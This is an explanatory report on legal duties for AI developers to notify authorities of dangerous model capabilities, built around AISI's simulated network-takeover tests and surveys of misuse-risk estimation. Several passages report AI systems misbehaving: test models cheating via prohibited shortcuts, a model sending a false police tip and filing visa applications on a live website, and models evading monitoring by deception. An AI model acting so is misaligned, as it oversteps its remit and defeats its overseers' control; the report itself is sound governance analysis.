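# Requiring AI developers to report dangerous capabilities without estimates of how likely misuse is

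## What is a duty to notify dangerous AI capabilities?

A duty to notify dangerous capabilities is a legal rule that requires a company developing artificial intelligence (AI) to tell a public authority when one of its models could help someone do serious harm, such as attacking infrastructure or making a weapon. The duty applies even if nobody has yet used the model to do harm. It falls on *frontier developers*, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, though laws and bills define that group differently, by computing power, revenue or capability. These companies can often measure what a model can do but can rarely estimate how likely anyone is to misuse it, so lawmakers have to decide whether a report without that estimate is useful.

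In spring 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government organisation, tested whether Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the US company Anthropic, could take over a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". The attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to takeover of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours for it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to complete the attack, which it did in three of ten attempts. Suppose a developer gets this result in its own tests, some weeks before it releases the model. Nobody outside the company has used the model, and no real network has been harmed. The company's staff have to decide whether to tell anyone about a capability that the owners of real networks don't know about.

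### The terms, applied to the case

The model in this case is a *hazard*, meaning something that could cause harm, described without saying how likely the harm is. The hazard that matters for AI law is a *dangerous capability*, an ability of a model that could materially help cause severe harm. Here it is the ability to take over a network without a human operator. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives other examples, including letting a non-expert design and make a new biological or chemical weapon, producing highly persuasive disinformation for individual targets, and evading human control by deception. The paper concedes that it is unclear when a capability counts as "sufficiently dangerous", and that its own definition is too imprecise for a regulator to use.

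*Severity* is how bad the harm would be. Taking over a hospital's network is far more severe than taking over a small shop's, even if the attacker goes through the same 32 steps. *Misuse likelihood* is the probability that someone will use a capability to cause a stated harm within a stated period, such as using this model to shut down a hospital's network within a year of its release. *Risk* combines likelihood and severity, in the simplest version by multiplying them. In an invented example, a harm that would cost $50 million has an expected loss of $50,000 if the misuse likelihood is 1 in 1,000, and $5 million if it is 1 in 10. The developer in the case has no basis for choosing between those two likelihoods.

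The three successes in ten attempts measure how often the model succeeds once somebody has set it to attack a network without defenders. They don't measure how many people would try such an attack, or against whom. Even the success rate is uncertain, since with only ten attempts a standard 95% interval runs from about 7% to about 65%. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* includes an argument from sceptics that GPT-5.5, a model from OpenAI, matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and that no cyber catastrophe followed its launch. The absence of a catastrophe is some evidence, though thin, about the likelihood of misuse over a short period, but it is no evidence that the capability is missing.

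*Uplift* is how much better a person does at a task with a model than with the tools they would otherwise use. AISI's network test measured the model working alone, so it did not measure uplift. To do that, the developer would have to recruit people of similar skill, give half of them the model and the other half only ordinary tools, and compare how far each half gets into the network. AISI has made this kind of comparison in biology. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, an article on AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, non-experts were almost five times more likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus from scratch with AI models than with the internet alone. A multiple like this should come with its base rate, because a fivefold increase could be a rise from 1% to 5% or from 15% to 75%, and an official would react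 quite differently to each.

*Elicitation* is the effort testers put into bringing out the most a model can do. Much of it depends on the computing budget, which testers count in tokens, the words or word fragments a model processes. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for an attempt on the network and found that Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. For a separate set of shorter cyber tasks, it capped the budget at 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledges that the cap, together with the institute's simple agent software, understates what models can do. GPT-5.5, for example, solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt under the cap, and also solved the sixth on every attempt when AISI removed the cap. A developer that puts little effort into elicitation can therefore report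 in good faith that its model lacks a capability that a patient attacker would find.

### How a capability test works

Testers choose a harmful task and build a safe copy of the setting where it would happen. In The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack, the model has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database by breaking into one machine after another, stealing passwords and other credentials on the way. Testers connect the model to an agent program, which passes its commands to the simulated machines and returns the results. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that the agent had a standard kit of hacking tools and that testers grouped the steps into nine milestones so they could score incomplete attacks. Testers also repeat the attempt, because the same model can succeed on one run and fail on the next. Mythos Preview completed an average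 of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

A successful test shows that a model has the ability under the test's conditions. AISI concluded from its result that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, once someone had got it inside. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system, because the simulation had no active defenders and did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms in a real company. The test also did not measure who would want to carry out such an attack, whether they could get hold of the model, or whether the developer's safeguards would stop them.

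Failures are harder to interpret. In the same round of tests, Mythos Preview could not complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on industrial control systems. AISI warned that this did not show the model was bad at attacking such systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network. The warning was justified, as a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model) completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six of ten. A negative result is of little use to an authority unless the developer says which version it tested and how hard it tried to get the model to succeed.

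### Three different reports

People often confuse three duties that could apply to a developer. A *capability notification* is due when the developer finds, or has good reason to believe, that a model has a dangerous capability. An *incident report* is due when a harmful or alarming event has happened. A *risk assessment* is due on a set date or at a stage in the model's life, such as a planned release, regardless of what the developer's tests have found.

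The only immediate step the simulated attack calls for is a capability notification. The attack is hard to describe as an incident under any of the usual definitions. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, defines an AI incident as an event that leads to consequences such as injury, disrupted infrastructure or loss of property. *The FRONTIER Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026), a bill in Congress, has a wider definition that includes theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its own developer to evade monitoring. None of these happens when a model attacks a simulated network because its testers told it to.

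Besides test results, a risk assessment has to consider possible attackers, safeguards, and whether the remaining risk is acceptable, which may take the developer in the case months. California's SB 53, whose text Counsel Stack reproduces, has separate channels for incident reports and for summaries of certain risk assessments. All three reports also differ from the looser practice of information sharing. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides from the US standards institute, describes sharing as a continuous exchange among companies, researchers and governments, and incident reporting as a formal notification to a designated authority.

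A proposal's title is a poor guide to which duty it contains. The US House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act*, a bill from June 2026, also covers capabilities that could help people make weapons. US Senator Maria Cantwell's policy framework would have developers promptly report "incidents", and the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists dangerous cyber capabilities and loss of control over autonomous agents among them. Such wording leaves developers unsure whether they must report a worrying test result or only something that has already gone wrong.

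### Why governments want to know early

The developer is usually the first to learn of a capability, and is sometimes surprised by it. Anderljung and colleagues, several of whom worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, argued that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse of a widely used model, and that models can spread quickly beyond anyone's control. They proposed registration and reporting requirements so that regulators could learn about development early enough to influence decisions. AISI could test Mythos Preview before deployment because it had access to the model, but an authority without access depends on what the developer chooses to tell it.

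Incident reports are designed to come after an incident, and they can come long after. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. The company detected this in late September and told the department in early October. That delay did little harm, but in a network attack on a hospital, patients would feel the effects before the authority received the report.

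Rapid progress is another reason to require notification. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete, measured by the time a human expert would need, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then both beat that trend. AISI does not present the trend as a forecast, but if it continued, an authority that learned of a capability five months late would already face models able to complete tasks twice as long. Officials also cannot rely on watching product launches, because the jump from three successes to six on The Last Ones came from a later version of a model they already knew about.

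Early notice about one model also helps people prepare for others. GPT-5.5, from a rival company, also finished The Last Ones, in three of ten attempts. When one developer reaches a capability, others are probably close behind, and a warning about the first model gives network owners time to install security updates, tighten access and keep better logs before the capability becomes common. This is the best argument for the duty, largely because it does not depend on knowing who will misuse which model. It does depend on someone having run the test, since a developer that never looks for a capability has no finding to report.

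### Whether such a duty exists

In September 2026, the United States had no broad legal requirement for developers to disclose alarming new capabilities that had not yet led to concrete harm, according to a Reuters explainer of 16 September carried by CNA. Other laws covered particular consequences. A listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and every state requires notice when certain personal data leak. A simulated attack leaks no personal data, and it requires no filing unless it matters to investors. These general rules would have allowed the developer in the case to keep quiet, though laws in California and the European Union impose some reporting duties.

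Since then, policy has changed on reporting incidents but hardly at all on reporting capabilities. In October, after Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through a live State Department website, a White House task force declared that AI companies must report incidents involving their models, as Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) first reported in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. The task force called disclosure a national security obligation, but according to Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, its statement gave no penalty or means of enforcement, which leaves its legal force unclear. Days later, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on "control incidents", in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's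 controls. The guidance also covers near-misses, which stop short of an incident but create a foreseeable risk of one. As Hoefer describes these categories, neither includes a test in which the model does what its testers asked.

Government access to models before release also remains voluntary. An executive order of 2 June 2026 directed agencies to set up a framework under which developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the order expressly rules out using the framework for mandatory licensing, and that a bill introduced on 10 November would make government review compulsory. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described the FRONTIER Act as still under revision in Congress at the start of December.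 On 4 December, Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) still listed mandatory incident reporting as one of the proposals and reported no consensus on what a final law would contain. Few governments elsewhere are far ahead. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh examined 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near-misses.

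Anyone drafting a capability duty to fill this gap must settle three questions. May the law compel a developer to report the simulated attack without any estimate of how likely misuse is? What can the authority not judge or decide without that estimate? Should the report go only to a national body, or also to the state and municipal services that would have to respond if someone used the model to attack a real hospital?

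## Why can developers rarely say how likely misuse is?

The developer whose model took over a simulated company network could try to estimate how likely misuse is before it reports anything. To estimate the probability that someone will use the model to shut down a hospital's network within a year of release, for example, it would need four numbers: how many people want to cause that harm, what share of them will try it with this model during the year, what share of those attempts will get past the model's safeguards, and what share of the remaining attempts will succeed against a real hospital.

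Multiplying the four numbers gives the expected number of successful attacks in the year. If that number is small, it nearly equals the probability of at least one successful attack. For larger numbers, the probability is 1 − e^(−λ) if attacks happen independently, where λ is the expected number. In an invented example, 1,000 people want to shut down a hospital, 1 in 100 of them tries with this model, 1 in 10 attempts gets past the safeguards, and 1 in 50 of those succeeds. The expected number is 0.02, so the misuse likelihood is about 2%.

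Now suppose the developer has measured the safeguards and the success rate perfectly, but its estimates of how many people want to do this and what share of them will try could each be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. If both errors go the same way, the expected number of attacks could be anywhere from 0.0002 to 2, and the likelihood of misuse from 0.02% to 86%. More testing of the model would not narrow these ranges, because it doesn't measure how many people want to do this or will try.

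The four numbers also affect each other. A higher success rate may attract attackers who would not otherwise have tried, as Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a project led by the non-profit SaferAI. A developer that estimates each number separately and multiplies them will miss this effect.

### Who knows which number

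Safeguards are the part a developer can measure most directly, by having testers ask the model for harmful help and counting how often it complies. Meta, for example, claimed that its Muse Spark model refused 98% of bioweapons requests, according to *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026). But that rate is per request, and an attacker can make many requests. If each rewording of a request had an independent 2% chance of getting through, an attacker who tried 50 rewordings would have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. Real attempts are not independent, and a skilled attacker learns from each refusal, so the true figure could be lower or higher. Murray and colleagues left safeguards out of their models, reasoning that determined attackers can currently get around most of them.

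A developer can also measure how often an attempt succeeds, but only under test conditions, such as a network without defenders. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, treats test results as most useful for showing that a capability exists, rather than for measuring how likely or harmful its use would be.

Governments may know more than developers about how many people want to cause the harm. Police and intelligence services investigate groups that have tried to get weapons or break into infrastructure, and a developer normally can't see their files. Public data are poor because, as Murray and colleagues explain, attackers publish little and mostly about their successes, while victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations and can only disclose the attacks they have noticed. A developer that runs its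 model on its own servers has a record of suspicious requests, which a government lacks. If governments and developers pooled what they knew, they could make a better estimate than either could alone, though they would still miss any attacker neither had detected.

Nobody knows how many people would take up a kind of attack if a model made it feasible. Murray and colleagues give the example of amateurs attacking the control systems of a nuclear processing site. If no amateurs do this today, multiplying their current number by any amount of uplift gives zero, so the analyst has to invent an absolute number for a group that does not yet exist.

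### What a laboratory trial of uplift found

Even the success rate, the part that looks most like an ordinary scientific measurement, is difficult to determine. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. A statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) as well as the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and had their safety classifiers, the filters that catch dangerous requests, switched off.

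The main outcome was finishing the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The trial could have missed a real benefit from the models. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. With so few finishers, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. After seeing this, the researchers pooled the results from all five tasks and estimated that AI help multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have cut success by a quarter or more than doubled it. The AI group did get further, with more people completing 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Both groups, however, rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

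Tests on a computer have had more alarming results. In AISI's study, which assessed written plans, novices with AI were almost five times more likely to write a feasible protocol. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) also tested novices on computer-based problems. Scale Labs, which took part in the study, reports that novices with AI consistently beat those with internet search and outdid trained experts on several benchmarks. But an earlier RAND Corporation exercise with 45 participants found that groups with an AI model did not write significantly better attack plans than groups with the internet alone. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), which describes that exercise, notes that biological knowledge is only one part of the chain leading to harm. An uplift figure therefore depends heavily on which part of the chain the researchers tested and which models they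 used.

Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025 and caution against using their result as a worst-case estimate for frontier AI. They also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

Uplift is a multiple, so even with a perfectly precise figure, developers would still need a base rate to estimate how likely misuse is. A trial cannot measure the base rate of misuse because its volunteers are not trying to hurt anyone.

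### Why past attacks are a poor guide

Insurers can estimate the likelihood of a house fire because there have been many house fires. But bioterrorist attacks have been very rare, as Righetti (2025) notes in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*. If nobody had caused a particular kind of catastrophe in 50 years, the usual 95% upper limit on its annual probability would still be about 6%, even if conditions had never changed in that time. That record would be compatible with a true annual probability of 3% or of 0.03%.

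Cyberattacks are far more common, and analysts have enough data to predict which known software flaws attackers will exploit. But attacks that would justify a warning to government are still rare, and records of ordinary attacks often omit information analysts need. Jackson and colleagues note that the usual databases of software vulnerabilities don't record whether AI was involved, even when other sources confirm that it was.

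Models also change faster than evidence of misuse builds up. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every few months, a year of misuse data mostly describes weaker models than the one the developer is about to release. It is getting harder, too, to say what attackers would have achieved without AI. Jackson and colleagues expect that, as AI becomes part of ordinary work, researchers will lose the baseline for measuring uplift and may have to recruit people for controlled studies instead.

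Attackers change their methods too. The ransomware group Cl0p used to both steal and encrypt its victims' data, but now increasingly only steals it. Murray and colleagues use this example to show why cyber risk models need constant revision, and add that ransom payments can vary greatly from year to year.

### The problem of intelligent attackers

Probabilistic risk assessment comes from engineering. Jackson and colleagues trace it to the *Reactor Safety Study*, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. Its analysts broke a reactor accident down into smaller failures, estimated the probability of each and combined the estimates. This works for valves and pumps because reinforcing a pump does not make the valve next to it more likely to fail. But an attacker who finds one hospital well defended may well move on to another.

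In 2008 the US National Research Council criticised the Department of Homeland Security's assessment of bioterrorism risk for assigning fixed probabilities to the choices of intelligent attackers, who can observe defences and change their plans. The probability of an attack by a given route depends on how well the government guards that route, and the government may have used an estimate of that probability to decide how well to guard it.

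The same thing can happen with an AI model. Suppose a developer estimates that 1 in 100 would-be attackers will use its model, and strengthens its safeguards in response. Some of those attackers will give up, but others will switch to a rival's model or to one they can download and run themselves. The estimate is now too high, but the likelihood that someone attacks a hospital with AI may hardly have changed. The developer can't predict misuse of its own model without knowing how good its rivals' safeguards are.

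Defenders of structured estimates replied that the estimates still help to rank threats. This has some merit, because an official with money to prepare for only one of two threats just needs to know which is larger. If the analyst has overestimated the number of terrorists tenfold for both, the order stays the same. The reply is weaker when the errors differ between threats, or when attackers switch to the threat the official did not prepare for.

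In his review of this debate, Righetti finds support for keeping such models simple, adding a qualitative discussion of the threat, and drawing on a representative range of experts. Many authors he cites prefer "semi-quantitative" analysis for terrorism because the data are sparse. Even so, two analysts of nuclear terrorism he cites, Bunn and Mueller, used similar models and came to vastly different conclusions.

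Rough estimates are also more useful to an authority comparing many models than to a developer with only one, which has nothing to rank. An authority with reports on twenty models could use the estimates to decide which models to examine first, provided that the developers had all made them in the same way.

### Forecasts of biological risk

Researchers have nevertheless tried to estimate such risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a study by Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) with 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. Participants estimated the risk that humans would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments.

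Most participants did not expect AI to reach that level until after 2030. The institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025, so the assumption behind the higher figure was already true when the study came out in July.

Safeguards affected the forecasts almost as much as capabilities did. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make a known virus, the median expert's forecast rose to 1.25%. It fell back to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaking (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and the law required sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. A developer can influence its own safeguards but can't know whether legislators will pass a screening law.

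Individual estimates vary widely around these medians. Parry, Williams and colleagues later asked 77 people about a similar outbreak in 2028, counting accidents as well as deliberate releases (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median was again 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

The same survey also asked respondents to predict the results of the trial by Hong and colleagues before they were out. The median prediction was that 27% of the AI group would finish the core tasks, but only 5% did. Virologists did worst, with a median prediction of 40%, and generalist forecasters did best, with 16%. Respondents therefore expected too little of AI on a written test and too much of it in a laboratory, and errors in both directions are hard to correct for.

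After learning the result, the 65 people who answered again lowered their median forecast of an outbreak only slightly, from 0.3% to 0.2%. When Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a future trial in which AI made novices five times more likely to succeed, the median rose to 0.7%, roughly double the original. This shows that uplift and likelihood are only loosely connected, which makes sense if most novices who could make a virus would never want to.

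Righetti's model splits the likelihood into more parts than these surveys do. It covers only lone attackers and very small groups who try to start an epidemic. Righetti estimates how many people have each level of training, what share could make a virus, what share the authorities would stop, what share would try in a given year, how often an attack would turn into an epidemic, and how many people would die. He puts the annual probability of such an epidemic at 0.15%, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 1.4%. If AI gave another 10% of science graduates the ability to make a virus and helped attackers plan, his estimate rises to 1.0%, with a range from 0.15% to 13%.

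Eleven reviewers, six subject experts and five forecasters, gave a median estimate of 0.1% for the present and 0.6% for the AI scenario, with ranges almost as wide. Intent is again the least certain input, and no test of a model could confirm either of Righetti's assumptions about it. He assumes that even in the most highly trained group, only about 0.3 people per million would try in a year, and in the AI scenario he doubles the much smaller shares for less trained people.

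The closeness of the central estimates is weak confirmation, because they come from overlapping groups of people who have read the same evidence. Righetti also co-authored the 2025 forecasting study and the laboratory trial, and the Forecasting Research Institute helped him run his survey of reviewers.

### Models of cyber risk

For cyberattacks, Murray and colleagues built nine models, each for a different kind of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the probability of success and the damage per attack. The researchers first estimated these quantities for attacks without AI. They then asked experts how each quantity would change if an AI model could solve cyber tasks of a given difficulty.

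The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. These experts made estimates for only one of the nine models, which covered ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, and revised them after a group discussion. For the other eight models, the researchers had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

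In seven of the nine models, expected damage was higher with the best AI available at the time than without it. But the human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the probability that a step in an attack would succeed. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 1, while a number of attackers has no upper limit. For the ransomware model, where the researchers could compare simulated experts with human ones, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These differences compound when the estimates are multiplied, and the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts'.

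Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures to make decisions. They did not model how defenders would respond to AI, and they think their results are more useful for comparing risks and finding the weak points in an attack. Others had defended bioterrorism estimates in much the same way.

### Which estimates are possible now

The *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities that drew on a conference of more than 100 participants, listed quantitative risk assessment for AI as an important open area of research. In September 2026 Jackson and colleagues still found no consensus on the best available method, or even on how to structure a model of AI risk. They note that most current models treat their inputs as independent, which is rarely justified.

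A developer can already tell an authority how often its model succeeded in a stated test and how often its safeguards failed against a stated amount of effort. More attempts would reduce the statistical error in both rates. The developer can also estimate uplift by paying for a trial, though a trial with 153 people over eight weeks produced an interval whose upper end was three and a half times its lower end.

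The studies offer at best a range of expert opinion on the likelihood of a catastrophe. The top of Righetti's 90% range for the present is 70 times the bottom, and the top of his reviewers' range is 100 times the bottom. These figures describe AI in general or a hypothetical level of capability. None of the studies estimates how likely anyone is to misuse one particular model, as the developer in the hospital example would have to do.

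A range this wide also lets a company choose an estimate that suits it. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, warned that limits on acceptable risk could give companies an incentive to produce artificially low estimates. They called existing risk estimates "highly unreliable" and recommended that companies base their decisions mainly on what a model can do. A company that wanted to avoid attention could pick a number near the bottom of Righetti's range and defend it in good faith, and an official would have no data to prove it wrong.

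## How does a hazard inventory differ from a full risk assessment?

A *hazard inventory* is a structured list of findings about what a model did in testing, each with its evidence and the conditions under which testers obtained it. A developer can write one even if it can't defend any estimate of how likely misuse is. A *full risk assessment* adds who might misuse the model, what obstacles they would face, how likely and severe the harm would be, and whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

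In safety engineering, a hazard inventory is the first step of a risk assessment. According to Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, engineers usually identify the hazards, then assess and control the risk from each one, decide how much risk to accept, and document the whole process. They often record the hazards in a *hazard log*, which tracks those that still need action. A law that requires only an inventory from developers stops this process after the first step, and someone else must do the rest or it won't get done.

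### The two forms, field by field

| Field | Hazard inventory | Full risk assessment | Who can fill it in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Yes | Yes | Developer, or an outside tester with access to the model |
| Test evidence | Yes | Yes | Developer or outside tester |
| Elicitation | Yes | Yes | Developer or outside tester |
| Access conditions | Yes, at the time of the report | Yes, including possible changes such as theft or a wider release | Developer |
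| Safeguards | Only whether they were on during the test | Yes, with evidence of how well they hold | Developer, ideally with outside testers |
| Threat actors | No | Yes | Central bodies with police or intelligence files; developer for its own users |
| Likelihood | No | Yes | Nobody reliably; developers and central bodies together could give a range |
| Severity | No, unless the law adds tiers | Yes | Central bodies, with the owners of likely targets and the local bodies that would respond |
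| Acceptability judgement | No | Yes | Developer for its own release decisions; legislators or a regulator for the public |

Access conditions are in both columns because the same capability can be available to very different groups of people. In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, the company rated the model "Critical", higher than its predecessor, but let only a small group of vetted customers use it. Without an access field, an inventory's entry for this release would be identical to one for a model open to everybody. A developer can fill in the field in one sentence without making a forecast.

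Threat actors are harder to assess. Anthropic has published an analysis of how malicious users misuse its generally available models and updated its filters as a result. But a developer has no records of misuse for a model it hasn't released.

### One test result as an inventory entry

AISI's May 2026 result for the newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview could appear in an inventory as follows:

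A newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts. The 95% interval for its success rate in this simulation is 31% to 83% (Wilson method). Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and performance would probably improve with more. Testers told the model to attack and gave it initial access to the network. The network was small, had no active defenders or defensive software, and carried no penalty for triggering alarms, so the result is not evidence about well-defended networks.

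The result is compatible with a true success rate of one in three, or of four in five. The entry has to name the method used to calculate the interval because other methods give different answers. A more cautious exact calculation, for example, gives 26% to 88%. Both intervals cover only chance variation between attempts in this simulation, not the difference between the simulation and a real company.

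Small samples also make it hard to compare versions. The earlier checkpoint had three successes, but if the two were equally good, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about 37% of the time. Only the newer checkpoint completed the second simulation, Cooling Tower, which is better evidence of improvement.

The entry still lacks two facts an official would want. The first is whether Anthropic's safety filters were on during the test, which AISI's account does not mention. In a separate round of tests in July 2026, AISI deliberately had the filters off and internet access on, and noted that the public does not get models in this form. The second is whether testers read the logs to see how the model succeeded. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models in a set of AISI cyber tests tried to get around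 the rules, for example by taking prohibited shortcuts. Such a shortcut might be just as useful to a real attacker, or it might exist only in the simulation.

### The same result as a risk assessment

Now suppose an official also asks how likely the hospital shutdown is. The developer needs at least three more inputs. The figures here are invented for illustration. The developer estimates that between 10 and 100 people would try to cause such a shutdown with this model within a year of its release, that between 1% and 10% of them would get past the safeguards, and that between 1% and 10% of those would succeed against a real hospital.

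Multiplying the three low figures gives 10 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.001 expected attacks in the year. Multiplying the three high figures gives 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. Because each input is uncertain by a factor of ten, the product is uncertain by a factor of a thousand. The probability of at least one successful attack is between 0.1% and 63%. If each attack cost $50 million, the expected loss would be between $50,000 and $50 million.

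The product reaches either end of the thousandfold range only if all three inputs are at the same end of their own ranges. If the errors are independent and the developer spreads its belief evenly over each range on a logarithmic scale, the middle 90% of products covers a factor of about 46, which puts the likelihood of an attack between about 0.5% and 19%. This much narrower range depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If a well-organised criminal group took an interest in the model, for instance, the number of attempts and the success rate could both rise.

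AISI's measurement contributes very little here. Even if a success rate from an undefended network applied to a hospital, the interval from 31% to 83% spans less than a factor of three, which is small compared with the uncertainty in the other inputs.

The developer would then have to say whether the risk is acceptable. If an authority had set a limit of 1% a year, the model would pass at the bottom of either range and fail at the top. Other industries have no agreed limit to borrow. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the maximum acceptable likelihood of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year, depending on the industry and country.

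The exercise shows which inputs are worth more work. The developer can pay people to attack its safeguards, and AISI plans simulations with active monitoring and real-time incident response, which would give better evidence of how likely an attack on a real hospital is to succeed. Neither would help estimate how many people would try such an attack.

An assessment also goes out of date when other models catch up. AISI found in 2025 that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were 6 to 10 months behind frontier models, and a later comparison found smaller gaps. Once attackers can download an equivalent model, the developer's estimate is a poor measure of the danger to hospitals. The inventory entry would still be an accurate record of what this checkpoint did.

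### Capability thresholds as a middle form

Many developers use *capability thresholds*, which fall between a hazard inventory and a full risk assessment. A capability threshold is a level of capability, set in advance, at which a developer has to take extra safety measures. A *risk threshold*, by contrast, limits the likelihood and severity of harm. In US aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour.

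Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds are better in principle than capability thresholds because they concern the harm itself and let regulators compare a cyber danger with a biological one in the same unit, such as expected deaths. Capability thresholds have no common unit, so a company could unknowingly accept far more risk from one capability than from another. But capability is much easier to evaluate because a developer can test for it.

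Capability is only a proxy for risk, which also depends on how many attackers there are, how skilled and willing they are, and how well society has prepared. Koessler and colleagues criticise companies for considering mostly whether a capability *could* cause large-scale harm. They warn that ignoring likelihood can make thresholds too strict, for example when attackers can't get access to the model or defences have improved. Thresholds can also be too lax if a modest capability becomes available to many more people than expected.

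Their solution is to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. A regulator or company would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then work out how a capability could lead to the harm, and then find the capability level at which the risk would exceed the limit. In the hospital example, it might conclude that the risk would exceed the limit once a model can take over a defended network without human help. Developers would then only need to test for that ability.

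This saves developers from estimating likelihood for every model, but the capability threshold still depends on an uncertain risk estimate. If that estimate could be wrong by a factor of a thousand, the threshold could be badly misplaced. Koessler and colleagues accept this, and recommend that risk estimates inform the choice of threshold without determining it.

A threshold can also leave out findings that an inventory would include. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, one way for a model to reach the second of three cyber tiers is to automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets". Six completed attacks in ten attempts in a simulation without defenders would clearly belong in an inventory, but they wouldn't qualify a model for the tier in this way because they wouldn't show that it can succeed against hardened targets.

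### How developers treat capability and risk

OpenAI wrote the *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its legal obligations in California and the European Union. In it, the company says it estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from loss of control. But the framework's tiers describe what a model can do or help someone do. The framework sets no numerical limit on the probability of harm, and OpenAI says it makes a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

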